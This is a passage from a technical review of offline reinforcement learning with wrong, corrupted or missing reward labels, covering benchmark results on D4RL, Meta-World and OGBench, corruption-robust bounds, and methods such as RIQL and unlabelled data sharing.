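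Before training on wrong labels in hopper and walker2d, they also deleted the steps in which the robot falls. The fair comparison is therefore with training on true labels after deleting the same steps, which the last column shows.

| Dataset (BC score) | Learner | True | Zero | Random | Reversed | True, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium (53.3) | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 88.1 |
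| | IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 43.0 |
| | CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 | 46.3 |
| hopper-medium-replay (26.7) | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 99.4 |
| | IQL | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| | CQL | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| walker2d-medium (68.1) | ATAC | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 | 86.4 |
| | IQL | 78.4 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 | 39.3 |
| | CQL | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
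| halfcheetah-medium-expert (67.9) | ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | – |
| | IQL | 94.8 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 | – |
| | CQL | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 | – |

The most striking results are on hopper-medium, where ATAC scored over 90 with every kind of wrong label, well above BC. The hopper stayed up for 457 steps on average in the recordings. With ATAC, it stayed up for 808 steps when trained on true labels and for at least 997 when trained on any of the wrong ones. In this dataset a recording's score is almost proportional to its length, so a policy that learns to stay up also learns to move forward.

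That link is weaker in hopper-medium-replay, where the data contain several ways of not falling. With reversed labels, PSPI kept the hopper upright for all 1,000 steps and scored 31.0, with almost no variation between runs. The bonus for staying upright is worth roughly that much on its own, so the robot was probably standing almost still. With true labels, PSPI scored 101.4. Li and colleagues conclude from such cases that a more diverse dataset can make the result worse when good labels aren't available.

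Offline learners don't ignore rewards in general, as results on two medium-expert datasets show. Halfcheetah recordings all have the same length, so survival time doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the scores of ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL fell to between 38 and 42 with reversed labels, about the score of the medium recordings alone. The learners had picked out the worse half of the data, as they should when maximising a reversed reward. The result was similar on walker2d-medium-expert, where ATAC, PSPI and IQL scored between 71 and 76 with reversed labels, while BC scored 103.

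Across all 15 datasets, the benefit was mostly in hopper. ATAC's worst score with a wrong label beat BC by 15 to 38 points on four of the five hopper datasets, by 23 on walker2d-medium-replay and by 5 on walker2d-medium. On halfcheetah it never beat BC by more than a fraction of a point. The expert datasets provide little evidence about survival either way. On walker2d-expert, every learner scored over 100 with every label, but BC also scored over 100, and it has no survival instinct.

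According to the exact calculations, IQL with zero labels should reduce to BC, and on 11 of the 15 datasets it scored within four points of BC. The largest gap was on hopper-expert, where IQL scored 67 and BC scored 111. An idealised version of CQL should also copy the data. The actual algorithm scored within two points of BC on four of the five halfcheetah datasets, but on walker2d-medium it scored 2.0 and BC scored 68.1.

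DT's scores barely changed with the labels, ranging from 62 to 64 on hopper-medium and from 78 to 81 on halfcheetah-medium-expert. This doesn't fit the calculation for DT, in which a DT trained on reversed labels and asked for a high reversed return imitates the medium recordings and scores in the low 40s on halfcheetah-medium-expert. Li and colleagues suggest that DT is insensitive to the labels because it doesn't explicitly maximise returns, but a network that used the requested return would still imitate different recordings when the labels changed. Perhaps the network made little use of the return because its input also includes up to 20 recent steps, from which it can probably tell a medium policy from an expert one.

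### Falls deleted along with the labels

The last column of the table suggests that deleting the falls, rather than the wrong labels, caused CQL's collapse on walker2d. With true labels, the deletion alone lowered CQL's score on walker2d-medium from 81.4 to 2.1. A version with a larger network fell from 81.0 to 0.1. IQL dropped from 78.4 to 39.3, which is lower than its score with any of the wrong labels. The poor scores of IQL and CQL on hopper and walker2d therefore can't be attributed to the labels, because the deletion had already caused much of the drop.

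Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes less stable when the data contain no terminals. That can't be the whole explanation, since the halfcheetah datasets have no terminals either and both learners do well on most of them. The trouble may lie at the end of each shortened recording, where the training target depends on the value of a state just before a fall, and the data contain no action taken from that state. ATAC and PSPI limit how extreme that value can become. A halfcheetah recording ends in the middle of an ordinary stride, so the network can estimate the value of its last state from many similar states in the data.

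ATAC largely passes this check. Deleting the falls changed its true-label score by less than six points on nine of the ten hopper and walker2d datasets. The exception is hopper-random, where the deletion raised that score from 5.6 to 18.8. ATAC scored 22.6 there with zero labels, 18.4 with random labels and 30.5 with reversed labels, so the deletion accounts for most of the advantage of zero labels over true ones, all of the advantage of random labels and about half the advantage of reversed labels. On hopper-medium, the same correction shrinks the lead of zero labels over true ones from 9.2 points to 5.9.

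Li and colleagues did not train ATAC with wrong labels on data that included falls, so these runs don't show how it would perform in that case. Their theory gives reason to expect trouble, because falling would then count as staying in the data. Deleting falls also requires some knowledge of the task. It is easy in hopper, where the simulator applies limits on height, tilt and joint speed. But it gives the learner indirect information about which outcomes to avoid, which is part of the purpose of a reward.

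### Settings chosen with the true reward

Each learner except DT has one or two settings that control its pessimism. For every dataset and every kind of label, Li and colleagues tried up to four combinations of settings, with two runs of each on D4RL and three on Meta-World. They kept the combination that scored best on the true task, then trained ten new runs with it, which reduces the effect of luck in the selection. They tuned the true-label policies the same way. But someone with only wrong labels couldn't choose settings this way, because they would have no true scores to compare.

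The tuning seems to have helped by choosing settings that make wrong labels matter less: a low β in ATAC and PSPI, a low multiplier on Q − V in IQL, and a high α in CQL. The table shows how often the tuning chose the extreme value on the 15 D4RL datasets.

| Setting that gives the labels least influence | Times chosen with true labels | Times chosen with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC, β = 0.1 | 4 | 11 |
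| PSPI, β = 0.1 | 2 | 8 |
| IQL, multiplier of 0.3 | 5 | 12 |
| CQL, α = 100 | 2 | 8 |

By chance, each of these values would come out best about 4 times out of 15, or 7 or 8 times for IQL, which had only two multipliers. When the labels were reversed, the tuning evidently tended to reduce their influence. Part of the measured robustness therefore comes from tuning by someone who could see the true score.

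It is hard to judge how large a part this plays, because the paper gives scores only for the winning settings. The hopper-medium result probably doesn't come from giving the labels little weight, since the chosen settings were β = 100 for zero and random labels and β = 1 for reversed ones. The average of two tuning runs can also be misleading. With random labels on hopper-medium-expert, PSPI averaged 101.1 in the two tuning runs and 58.8 in the ten new ones.

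Someone without a true reward could fix the setting in advance or have people watch a few trained policies. Measuring how robust a learner is in practice would require testing such a procedure, or at least reporting the scores for every setting.

### Robot-arm tasks that end at success

In the Meta-World tasks, a simulated arm has to do something such as open a door, press a button or insert a peg. Finishing sooner is better, so a long episode suggests poor performance. Li and colleagues made 110 recordings for each of 15 tasks, 10 with a scripted policy and 100 with the same script plus random noise in its actions. They tested each trained policy on goals that were absent from the data.

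With wrong labels, ATAC and PSPI generally did about as well as BC or better. In the peg task, BC succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true labels, 88% with zeros, 83% with random labels and 92% with reversed ones. In the task of reaching for a point, BC succeeded 59% of the time and ATAC between 81% and 86%, whichever labels it used. The reward mattered more in the task of pushing an object, where ATAC succeeded 48% of the time with true or zero labels, 34% with random labels and 27% with reversed ones, compared with 19% for BC.

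On other tasks, ATAC did worse with zero rewards than BC. ATAC opened a drawer 72% of the time with true labels but only 35% with zeros, while BC did so 88% of the time. In the *hand-insert* task, ATAC's success rate fell from 80% with true labels to 36% with zeros, slightly below BC's 39%. In picking an object out of a bin, ATAC succeeded 41% of the time with true labels and 49% with zeros, compared with 72% for BC, so wrong labels didn't cause its poor result there. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting, or difficulty passing values back through long episodes.

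In the peg task, IQL again closely matched BC with zero labels, at 61%, but fell to 34% with random labels and 11% with reversed ones. CQL opened a door 82% of the time with true labels, 7% with zero labels and never with reversed labels. Missing terminals are a less plausible explanation for these drops, because every successful recording ended with a terminal.

The results for ATAC and PSPI are impressive because, with random or reversed labels, a failed attempt usually collects more reward than a quick success. The learner has to give up this extra reward because the recording of the failed attempt stops without a terminal state.

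But Li and colleagues created this difference themselves by making episodes end at success, and they used that version in all their Meta-World runs. The change is realistic, since many people who record robots stop recording at success. Even if every reward in the dataset is zero, a terminal still marks each successful recording. A learner that can use terminals gets much the same information from them as from a label of 1 on the last step. The experiments therefore tested wrong rewards alongside correct success flags. If a faulty judge decided which attempts had succeeded, as often happens with robot data, the flags would be wrong too.

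### Which benchmarks show that the reward matters

These results complicate comparisons between learners. On hopper-medium, ATAC scores 84.8 with true labels and IQL scores 57.4, but ATAC scores 94.0 when every reward is set to zero, so its lead may have nothing to do with how it uses the labels. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, true labels add 45 points to ATAC's zero-label score and 38 to IQL's, so a comparison there at least partly reflects how the learners use rewards. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training every learner on wrong labels as well as true ones.

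Li and colleagues also use the wrong-label scores to calculate the estimated bias defined earlier, which rises as the lowest of the three scores approaches the best possible score. With the best possible score set at 100, the estimate for ATAC is 11.8 on hopper-medium, 1.9 on hopper-medium-replay and 1.7 on halfcheetah-medium-expert. ATAC's lowest scores on hopper-expert and walker2d-expert are above 100, so they count the bias as infinite. On hopper-medium, however, the estimate is only 2.1 for IQL and 1.6 for CQL. A low estimate can therefore mean that the data don't favour good behaviour or that the learner failed for some other reason, such as the deleted falls.

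Choosing datasets by how much performance drops has a similar weakness. For their work on learned rewards, Shin and colleagues kept five datasets on which performance dropped by about 20% or more. Halfcheetah-random qualified with a drop of 20.0%, but AWR's return on it was only 11 with true labels, while CQL's was 3,141. A dataset on which the chosen learner barely works is a poor choice for comparing reward models, even if the labels make a measurable difference.

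Researchers who learn rewards from human preferences have heeded this warning. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that earlier work in the field relied mainly on D4RL, where a policy can score well with a wrong reward. The paper uses other data instead. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses medium-replay datasets from the 2024 paper because learners cannot solve them with random or constant rewards. The zero-label runs in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* follow Shin and colleagues.

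Scores on D4RL have also become too high to separate methods, so work on new offline learners has been moving away from it. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) still uses D4RL, but with only 10,000 recorded steps per task. A smaller sample makes the tasks harder without making the labels more important, because if long recordings are the good ones in the full dataset, they probably are in the sample too.

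Both papers also use OGBench, where the labels matter more. *OGBench* (2024) introduced 85 datasets in eight types of environment for learners that receive a goal at run time, so the original data contain no rewards. For ordinary offline RL, researchers use its single-task variants. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) explains that each environment has five test goals, and each variant labels the same recordings with a reward for one of them. If every label were zero and nothing else distinguished the variants, all five datasets would be identical. A learner would then produce the same policy for every goal, apart from chance differences in training, and that policy could hardly do well at all five.

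Terminals could also confound this test. Episodes in these variants end when the robot reaches the goal, and if the training data mark that step as terminal, the five datasets still differ with every reward label set to zero. A clean test of reward sensitivity on OGBench would have to remove the terminal marks as well, or report results with and without them.

Evidence from other settings is more limited. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) trained three learners to brake for pedestrians initially hidden from the car, and compared several ways of labelling the data. With a method that assigns rewards of zero, training stayed fast and stable for BPPO, which starts from a cloned policy and improves it in small steps. IQL and CQL were affected significantly more, which the paper attributes to errors that build up as these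 two learners pass value estimates back from later states to earlier ones. The paper compares average reward during training, whose scale changes with the labelling method, so the results are better evidence about stability than about how well the cars braked.

*RM-VLM* (2026) used labels from a vision-language model on OGBench's *scene* tasks, in which a robot arm handles several objects. On a task that involves closing and locking, FQL, whose policy is a flow model, succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 53% for IQL with the same labels. The paper concludes that FQL copes better with labelling errors. That may be right for this task, but FQL did worse than IQL on the two tasks with cubes, and two learners can differ on a task even when every label is correct. Comparing each learner's score with its own score under true labels would show how much of the gap is due to labelling errors.

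## Bounds and tests when only some labels are corrupted

In practice, errors more often affect an unknown subset of a dataset's records, perhaps 5% or 30%, than every reward. Theorists have worked out how much such errors can worsen a learned policy in the worst case, and several experiments have measured the effect on standard datasets.

### Errors concentrated on one action

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a contamination model from robust statistics. An adversary inspects a clean dataset of N records (s, a, r, s′) and replaces any εN of them with arbitrary ones. The learner sees only the altered dataset. The guarantees hold for the worst possible choice of errors, so they cover both deliberate poisoning and accidental errors.

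The analysis concerns linear problems. In these, d numbers called features describe each pair of state and action, and the expected reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of the features. A problem with a separate table entry for every pair is a special case, with d equal to the number of pairs. If an episode has H steps and expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of

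d · H · ε.

This limit holds even if the adversary changes nothing but rewards.

Suppose a robot can use 100 different grips, and each grip makes up 1% of the data. An adversary who may change 1% of the records can relabel every attempt with one grip, making that grip's labels worthless. An adversary limited to 0.1% can relabel a tenth of those attempts and raise the grip's apparent success rate by up to 0.1. If another grip's true success rate is 0.05 higher, the relabelled grip can then look 0.05 better, and the learner can't tell whether the difference is real. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of records the adversary may change grows with the dataset, and the errors all push the estimate in the same direction instead of averaging out as independent noise would.

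Errors spread evenly over the grips do much less damage. If 0.1% of the labels for each grip are wrong, no grip's average changes by more than 0.001. A learned reward model's errors can be closer to the concentrated kind. For instance, a model that gives reward for the wrong drawer makes most of its mistakes on one type of behaviour.

### How the guarantee depends on coverage

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm. It works backwards from the last step of the episode and fits Q-values with a regression method that limits the influence of outliers. If the data cover every direction in the space of features, the loss is at most a term that vanishes with more data plus a constant times

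(σ + H) · H² · ε / ξ.

Here σ is the noise in the rewards, and ξ measures how well the data cover the least covered direction. Since ξ cannot exceed 1/d, the guarantee is at best of order dH³ε, which matches the lower bound in d and ε but not in H. If ε is larger than ξ, corrupted records can account for all the data in the least covered direction, and the guarantee is meaningless.

Most datasets cover only some policies, so the algorithm needs pessimism, and the bound on its loss grows with √(κε), where κ is a version of the coverage ratio in single-policy concentrability. With 1% of records wrong (ε = 0.01), √ε is 0.1, so the guarantee is much weaker than one proportional to ε. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the same √ε appears in results on single-agent problems, two-player games and learning from human preferences.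 It is an open question whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

Even in a trivial problem, the worst-case error in estimated values is at least proportional to √ε. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) constructs two tasks, each with one state and one action, whose corrupted rewards look identical although their true values differ by at least 0.5σ√ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01, σ = 1 and γ = 0.99, that difference is 5. This limit applies to estimating values, not to choosing actions, because each task has only one action. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) gives an algorithm for online data whose error matches the limit when only rewards are corrupted.

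With partial coverage, the learner also has to know roughly how many records are wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions, which could be two grips. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 attempts. All 100 attempts with grip A are labeled successes, as are half of the 900 attempts with grip B. A may always work, or it may never work and an adversary changed 10% of the labels. The data are the same in both cases. A learner that performs well on clean data has to choose A, and if the labels were changed, its success rate is 0.5 below the best possible. A learner that allows for 10% wrong labels calculates a worst-case success rate of 0 for A and about 0.39 for B, so it chooses B, and it falls short by the same 0.5 if the data were clean. An online learner could try A a few more times to find out whether it works.

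### Larger function classes and sparse problems

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, extend the theory beyond linear problems and count errors by size. Their total ζ adds up how far the errors shift the training targets, which consist of the reward plus the value of the next state. Many small errors can therefore count as much as a few large ones. For n episodes with returns between 0 and 1, corruption adds at most about

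ζ / (n · C)

to the loss, where C measures how thoroughly the data explore the problem. In a linear problem with good exploration, this becomes dζ/n, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case. With 10,000 episodes, a total ζ of around 100 leaves the loss at the same order as with clean data.

The method gives less weight to records that few others resemble, because these influence the fitted values most and errors in them do the most harm. The theory requires the user to know ζ, although Ye and colleagues suggest a default weighting for when it is unknown. The bound with C also requires data that explore the whole function class, a stronger condition than covering one good policy.

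Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, consider problems with more features than recorded episodes, where bounds that grow with the number of features, d, are useless. They assume that only s of the d features matter, though the learner doesn't know which. When an adversary can alter a fraction ε of the episodes and the data cover one good policy, their bound grows with √(sκε) instead of √(dκε). If 10 of 10,000 features matter, this makes the bound about 32 times smaller.

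Zhang and colleagues' form of pessimism, a separate penalty for every state and action, works poorly here because a learner that can't identify the relevant features has to make the penalties too large. Tran and colleagues avoid these penalties by using an actor and a critic. The most accurate version of their method has to search over subsets of features, which takes too long in large problems. A faster version has a regression guarantee in which the squared error grows with √ε instead of ε, the corrupted fraction, so 1% corruption contributes on the order of 0.1 to the squared error instead of 0.01.

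### Corrupting one part of the record at a time

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested practical learners by changing 30% of the records in D4RL's medium-replay datasets. They corrupted one element at a time: the reward, the action, the observation (the recorded state s) or the next state s′, which they call the dynamics.

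In the random version, they added noise of up to one standard deviation to each number in an action, observation or next state. They replaced rewards with random values between −30 and 30. In the adversarial version, they used a previously trained critic to search for the changes to actions, observations and next states that lowered the estimated value most. They flipped the sign of rewards.

The table averages their normalised scores over halfcheetah, walker2d and hopper. EDAC is a pessimistic learner that trains many Q-networks and assigns lower values to actions on which they disagree. RIQL (Robust IQL) is the paper's own method.

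| Wrong in 30% of records | BC | EDAC | CQL | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, random | 24 | 15 | 58 | 59 | 71 |
| Actions, random | 26 | 77 | 51 | 63 | 73 |
| Observations, random | 22 | 1 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| Next states, random | 24 | 1 | 10 | 19 | 58 |
| Rewards, adversarial | 24 | 40 | 38 | 58 | 65 |
| Actions, adversarial | 12 | 33 | 19 | 31 | 54 |
| Observations, adversarial | 23 | 12 | 48 | 34 | 52 |
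| Next states, adversarial | 24 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 54 |

Reward errors generally hurt performance less than errors in observations or next states. IQL scored 58 or 59 with wrong rewards, but 19 or 9 with wrong next states. The comparison with actions is less clear, because random errors harmed IQL slightly less in actions than in rewards, while adversarial errors harmed it much more.

The attacks in the table weren't equally strong. The random reward attack was severe. Yang and colleagues chose the range of ±30 because smaller random rewards did little damage, whereas an expert hopper earns only about 3 per step. IQL still coped with this attack better than with modest noise in the next state. The adversarial reward attack was comparatively mild because it didn't involve a search for the most harmful change.

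A wrong next state can distort a training target much more than a wrong reward. The target is r + γV(s′), and with γ = 0.99, V(s′) can be up to 100 times as large as a single reward. Yang and colleagues found that corrupted next states produced many extreme targets in hopper, while corrupted rewards hardly changed the distribution. A wrong reward also leaves the recorded states and actions intact, so a learner that imitates them still has accurate examples. BC doesn't use rewards or next states at all, so its score is 24 in all four of those rows.

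Ye and colleagues got more mixed results, with wrong rewards sometimes doing more harm than wrong dynamics. They tested UWMSG, which adds their weighting to a pessimistic learner called MSG. Under random corruption, its average raw return over the same three robots was 3,837 with wrong rewards and 1,940 with wrong dynamics. Under adversarial corruption, the order reversed, mostly because of halfcheetah, and the averages were 1,067 with wrong rewards and 2,007 with wrong dynamics. The weighting helped in all six reward tests, although the gain on hopper with adversarial rewards was small, from 651 to 751.

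### How much of the true reward survives

To interpret the reward tests, suppose a step's true reward is r and 30% of such steps are mislabeled. If the wrong labels are random with a mean of zero, the average label is 0.7r, however wide their range. If the wrong labels are −r, the average is 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r. Yang and colleagues also ran a harsher test in which the wrong labels were −2r, which lowers the average to 0.1r.

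| Change to 30% of the rewards | Average label | IQL, walker2d | IQL, hopper | RIQL, walker2d | RIQL, hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, between −30 and 30 | 0.7r | 65 | 70 | 83 | 85 |
| Random, between −60 and 60 | 0.7r | 56 | 62 | 82 | 85 |
| Sign flipped | 0.4r | 74 | 57 | 85 | 66 |
| Sign flipped and size doubled | 0.1r | 23 | 25 | 81 | 36 |

Doubling the range of the random rewards lowered IQL's score by 8 or 9 points. Doubling the size of the flipped rewards lowered it by 51 points on walker2d and 33 on hopper, leaving it not far above BC, which scores 16 and 20. This is roughly what we would expect if IQL learns from the average label. When that average is close to zero, IQL should score close to BC, as it does with zero labels. Each score is an average of only four runs, and some scores varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

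These tests are far from the experiments in which every reward was wrong. With 30% of labels flipped, a better action still has a better average label. Yang and colleagues replaced at most 50% of rewards with random ones, which still leaves an average of 0.5r. They also chose the corrupted records at random, so the errors weren't concentrated on one kind of behaviour, as they are in the theory's worst case.

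### What makes IQL and RIQL robust

Averaged over all the random attacks, IQL lost 31% of its clean-data performance, compared with 69% for EDAC and 0.4% for BC. To find out why IQL held up, Yang and colleagues removed parts of it. Without expectile regression, which IQL uses to estimate values, it performed worse but still worked. When they kept expectile regression but trained the policy to maximize the Q-values directly, the score dropped almost to zero, well below BC. IQL's robustness seems to come mainly from its weighted imitation of recorded actions.

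RIQL makes three changes to IQL. The first is to rescale the observations using the average and spread of all recorded states and next states. Earlier work found that rescaling makes little difference on clean data, but it helped IQL under most kinds of corruption.

Its second change replaces the squared error in the Q-network's training with the *Huber loss*, which grows quadratically for small errors but only linearly for large ones, so extreme targets influence the fit less. This change mattered most in an ablation with all four elements corrupted.

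RIQL also changes how the learner combines its Q-networks. Standard IQL trains two and uses the lower estimate. This tends to penalise corrupted records, because the networks disagree more on them, but it can push values down without limit when next states are wrong. RIQL trains three or five networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates, so the user can adjust the penalty. Unlike ordinary pessimism, this penalty also applies to records within the data that look corrupted.

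The Huber loss may explain why RIQL still scored 81 on walker2d when 30% of rewards had been flipped in sign and doubled. For a true reward r, the mean label is then 0.1r but the median is still r, and the Huber loss moves the estimate from the mean towards the median. This could cause errors with the success labels common in robot data. If a grip works 40% of the time, its mean label is 0.4 but its median is 0, so a learner that fits something close to the median would treat the grip as useless. The tests don't show this problem because rewards in these walking tasks come at every step and vary much less for the same action.

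RIQL also had an advantage in tuning. Yang and colleagues searched up to 24 combinations of its new settings and used different ones for different robots and types of corruption, while IQL's main settings stayed fixed. As with the tuning by Li and colleagues, a user in practice would lack the information to do this. Even with this tuning, RIQL scored only slightly higher on medium-expert data with random reward errors, averaging 99 compared with 94 for both IQL and CQL.

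### Later methods and what they test

In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) use a different optimiser for only the network that estimates V(s). Before each update, the optimiser shifts the network's weights in the direction that increases the error most, computes the correction there, and applies it to the original weights. The aim is to find weights for which small disturbances make little difference.

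The new optimiser raised IQL's average from 34 to 44 under random corruption and from 22 to 36 under adversarial corruption. It raised RIQL's average less, from 34 to 39 and from 38 to 40, and lowered RIQL's score in 4 of 12 tests. Xu and Chen tested wrong observations and a mixture of wrong observations, actions and rewards, but not wrong rewards alone, so we can't tell from these results whether the method helps with reward errors. In their random tests, RIQL without the new optimiser did no better on average than IQL without it, which is a reason to be cautious about RIQL's advantage.

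Other methods try to identify or repair bad records. According to Xu and Chen's summary, TRACER looks for records that disagree with a learned model of the environment, and ADG uses a diffusion model to recover clean data before training. Robust Decision Transformer, from *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024), adapts the return-conditioned approach to corrupted data. A consistency check like TRACER's is better suited to wrong next states than to systematic reward errors, because a judge that always accepts the wrong drawer gives consistent labels.

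Houssaini and colleagues tested DriftQL's robustness by changing the data collection in two OGBench tasks so that 20%, 30% or 40% of actions were random. This test doesn't involve wrong rewards either. DriftQL did best at every level on a task with a cube. In a large maze, ReBRAC was ahead at the lower levels and DriftQL at 40%. The change to the collection rule suggests that the robot carried out the random actions. If so, the records were accurate and only the behaviour was worse. In Yang and colleagues' action tests, by contrast, the recorded action was not the one that led to the recorded next state.

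### Why the bounds allow success with entirely wrong rewards

The guarantees become empty long before every label is wrong. For IQL, Yang and colleagues prove that corruption lowers the return by at most

2R/(1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N),

plus imitation errors that usually shrink with more data. R is the largest possible reward, M measures coverage, and ζ is again a total amount of corruption, with N as the number of records. Suppose R = 1, M = 1 and γ = 0.99, so that no return can exceed 100. The bound falls below 100 only if ζ/N is less than 0.000025. Flipping a reward from 1 to −1 adds 4 to ζ in their definition, so this allows about six flipped labels per million. The proof also assumes that the learner has already found the correct value function, which wrong rewards would normally prevent. Yang and colleagues point out that their theorem allows errors in every record, but this helps only if nearly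 all of the errors are tiny.

A learner with an empty guarantee may still succeed, because the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues describes the worst case over tasks and errors. The bound relies on two actions that both appear in the data but have different true rewards, so that wrong labels can make the learner choose the worse one. Under a strong positive bias, a learner that stays in the data can't make such harmful choices, so wrong labels can change which policy it picks with little loss of true reward.

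If a learner meets the assumptions of both theories, the smaller of the two limits applies to its loss of true return. If policies that stay in the data differ by at most 10 points of true return, the learner loses no more than about 10 points, even with completely wrong rewards. If only a few labels are wrong and the contamination bound is 3, it loses at most 3 points, however varied the data are.

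Positive bias doesn't protect the learner when the states or actions are wrong. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, an adversary can insert invented records that make an untried action appear to lead somewhere safe. The learner would then treat that action as part of the data and would not avoid it for being untried. A wrong reward can't add an action to the dataset; it can only make a recorded one look better or worse.

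A learner that trains on fresh trials is not constrained by a fixed dataset. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied language models that write new answers to maths problems and earn a reward for matching a reference answer. Earlier work had reported that this training succeeds even when every reference answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang checked the dataset behind one such result and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed these, training on wrong answers gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on clean data, and training on random answers left the model worse than before training. Accuracy also fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose.

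*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) recovered up to 6.7 percentage points on maths tasks by estimating how often a reward model errs in each direction and correcting for it. Zhu and Kang tried a related correction on their data and found no significant benefit, which they attribute to errors that depend on the question rather than occurring at random.

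## Filling in missing rewards with zeros or learned estimates

Missing labels are easier to handle than corrupted ones, because the developer knows which records lack them. Often a small set of recordings has trustworthy rewards and a much larger set has none, perhaps because the robot was doing another task or nobody had time to judge the attempts. The developer can discard the larger set, assign the same reward throughout it, or train a model on the labelled set to estimate the missing rewards.

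### The lowest reward for every unlabelled step

In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose unlabelled data sharing (UDS). This method gives every unlabelled step the lowest reward in the task, rescaled to 0, then trains CQL on the labelled and unlabelled data together.

If a fraction f of the records for some state and action have labels, the average label there is f · r instead of r. This does little harm if f is the same everywhere. When a random tenth of the data has labels, every average label is a tenth of the true reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. (CQL's penalty does gain weight relative to the smaller rewards, which keeps the policy closer to the data.)

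Filling in zeros does harm when f, the fraction of attempts that are labelled, varies between actions. Suppose grip A works 90% of the time and grip B 30%. Each has ten labelled attempts, and the unlabelled set adds 990 attempts with grip A, all given a reward of zero. The average reward is then 0.009 for A and 0.3 for B, so the worse grip appears better.

Yu and colleagues prove that the return of the learned policy is at least the return of the pooled behaviour policy, minus a reward bias and a sampling error, plus the improvement that CQL finds in the data. The reward bias is

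1/(1 − γ) · Σ [d_μ(s, a) − d_π(s, a)] · (1 − f(s, a)) · r(s, a),

where d_μ and d_π are the shares of time that the pooled behaviour and the learned policy spend on each state and action. The bias is large if the learned policy avoids rewarding behaviour that mostly lacks labels, such as grip A. Extra data reduce the sampling error, which grows with 1/(1 − γ)², while the reward bias grows only with 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first factor by 100 and the second by 10, so zeros are more likely to pay off in long tasks.

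The paper also explains why zeros might work better than a trained reward model. The errors in UDS all make rewards too low. A reward model also makes some rewards too high, and training pushes the policy toward the actions with those overestimated rewards.

Conservative data sharing (CDS), a refinement, keeps the zeros but gives an unlabelled step more weight if its current CQL value is high compared with the values in the labelled set.

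### What the extra data bring

The table gives normalised scores on hopper, averaged over ten runs. Each labelled set has 10,000 steps and each unlabelled set about a million.

| Labelled | Unlabelled | Labelled data only | UDS | UDS with CDS | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
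| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

UDS did better than discarding the unlabelled data in five of the seven cases. The two failures have different causes. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, true rewards would have raised the score to 38.9, so the zeros caused the failure. With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, true rewards did no better than zeros, so the problem was adding a hundred times as much mediocre behaviour.

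The largest gains came from unlabelled expert data, and learners tend to do well on expert data whatever the reward labels are. Yu and colleagues list no run in which every reward is zero, including those in the labelled set, so the 10,000 labelled steps may not have contributed to the score of 95.9 in the last row.

Those steps can even hurt performance. When Yu and colleagues cut the expert set to 10,000 steps, the same size as the random set, UDS scored 10.0, compared with 71.9 for true rewards. Hopper gives a bonus for every upright step, so the pooled labels gave positive rewards to the random policy's behaviour and zero to the expert's. With a million expert steps, imitation probably outweighed this bias.

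The method works better in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so most of the filled-in zeros are correct. With only 10,000 labelled expert steps, CQL scored 17.2 in the medium maze and 0.7 in the large one. UDS raised these scores to 82.7 and 33.1, and CDS raised the large-maze score further, to 47.1. With true rewards for all the data, CQL scored 83.1 and 50.2. With a trained reward predictor, the score was 0 in both mazes.

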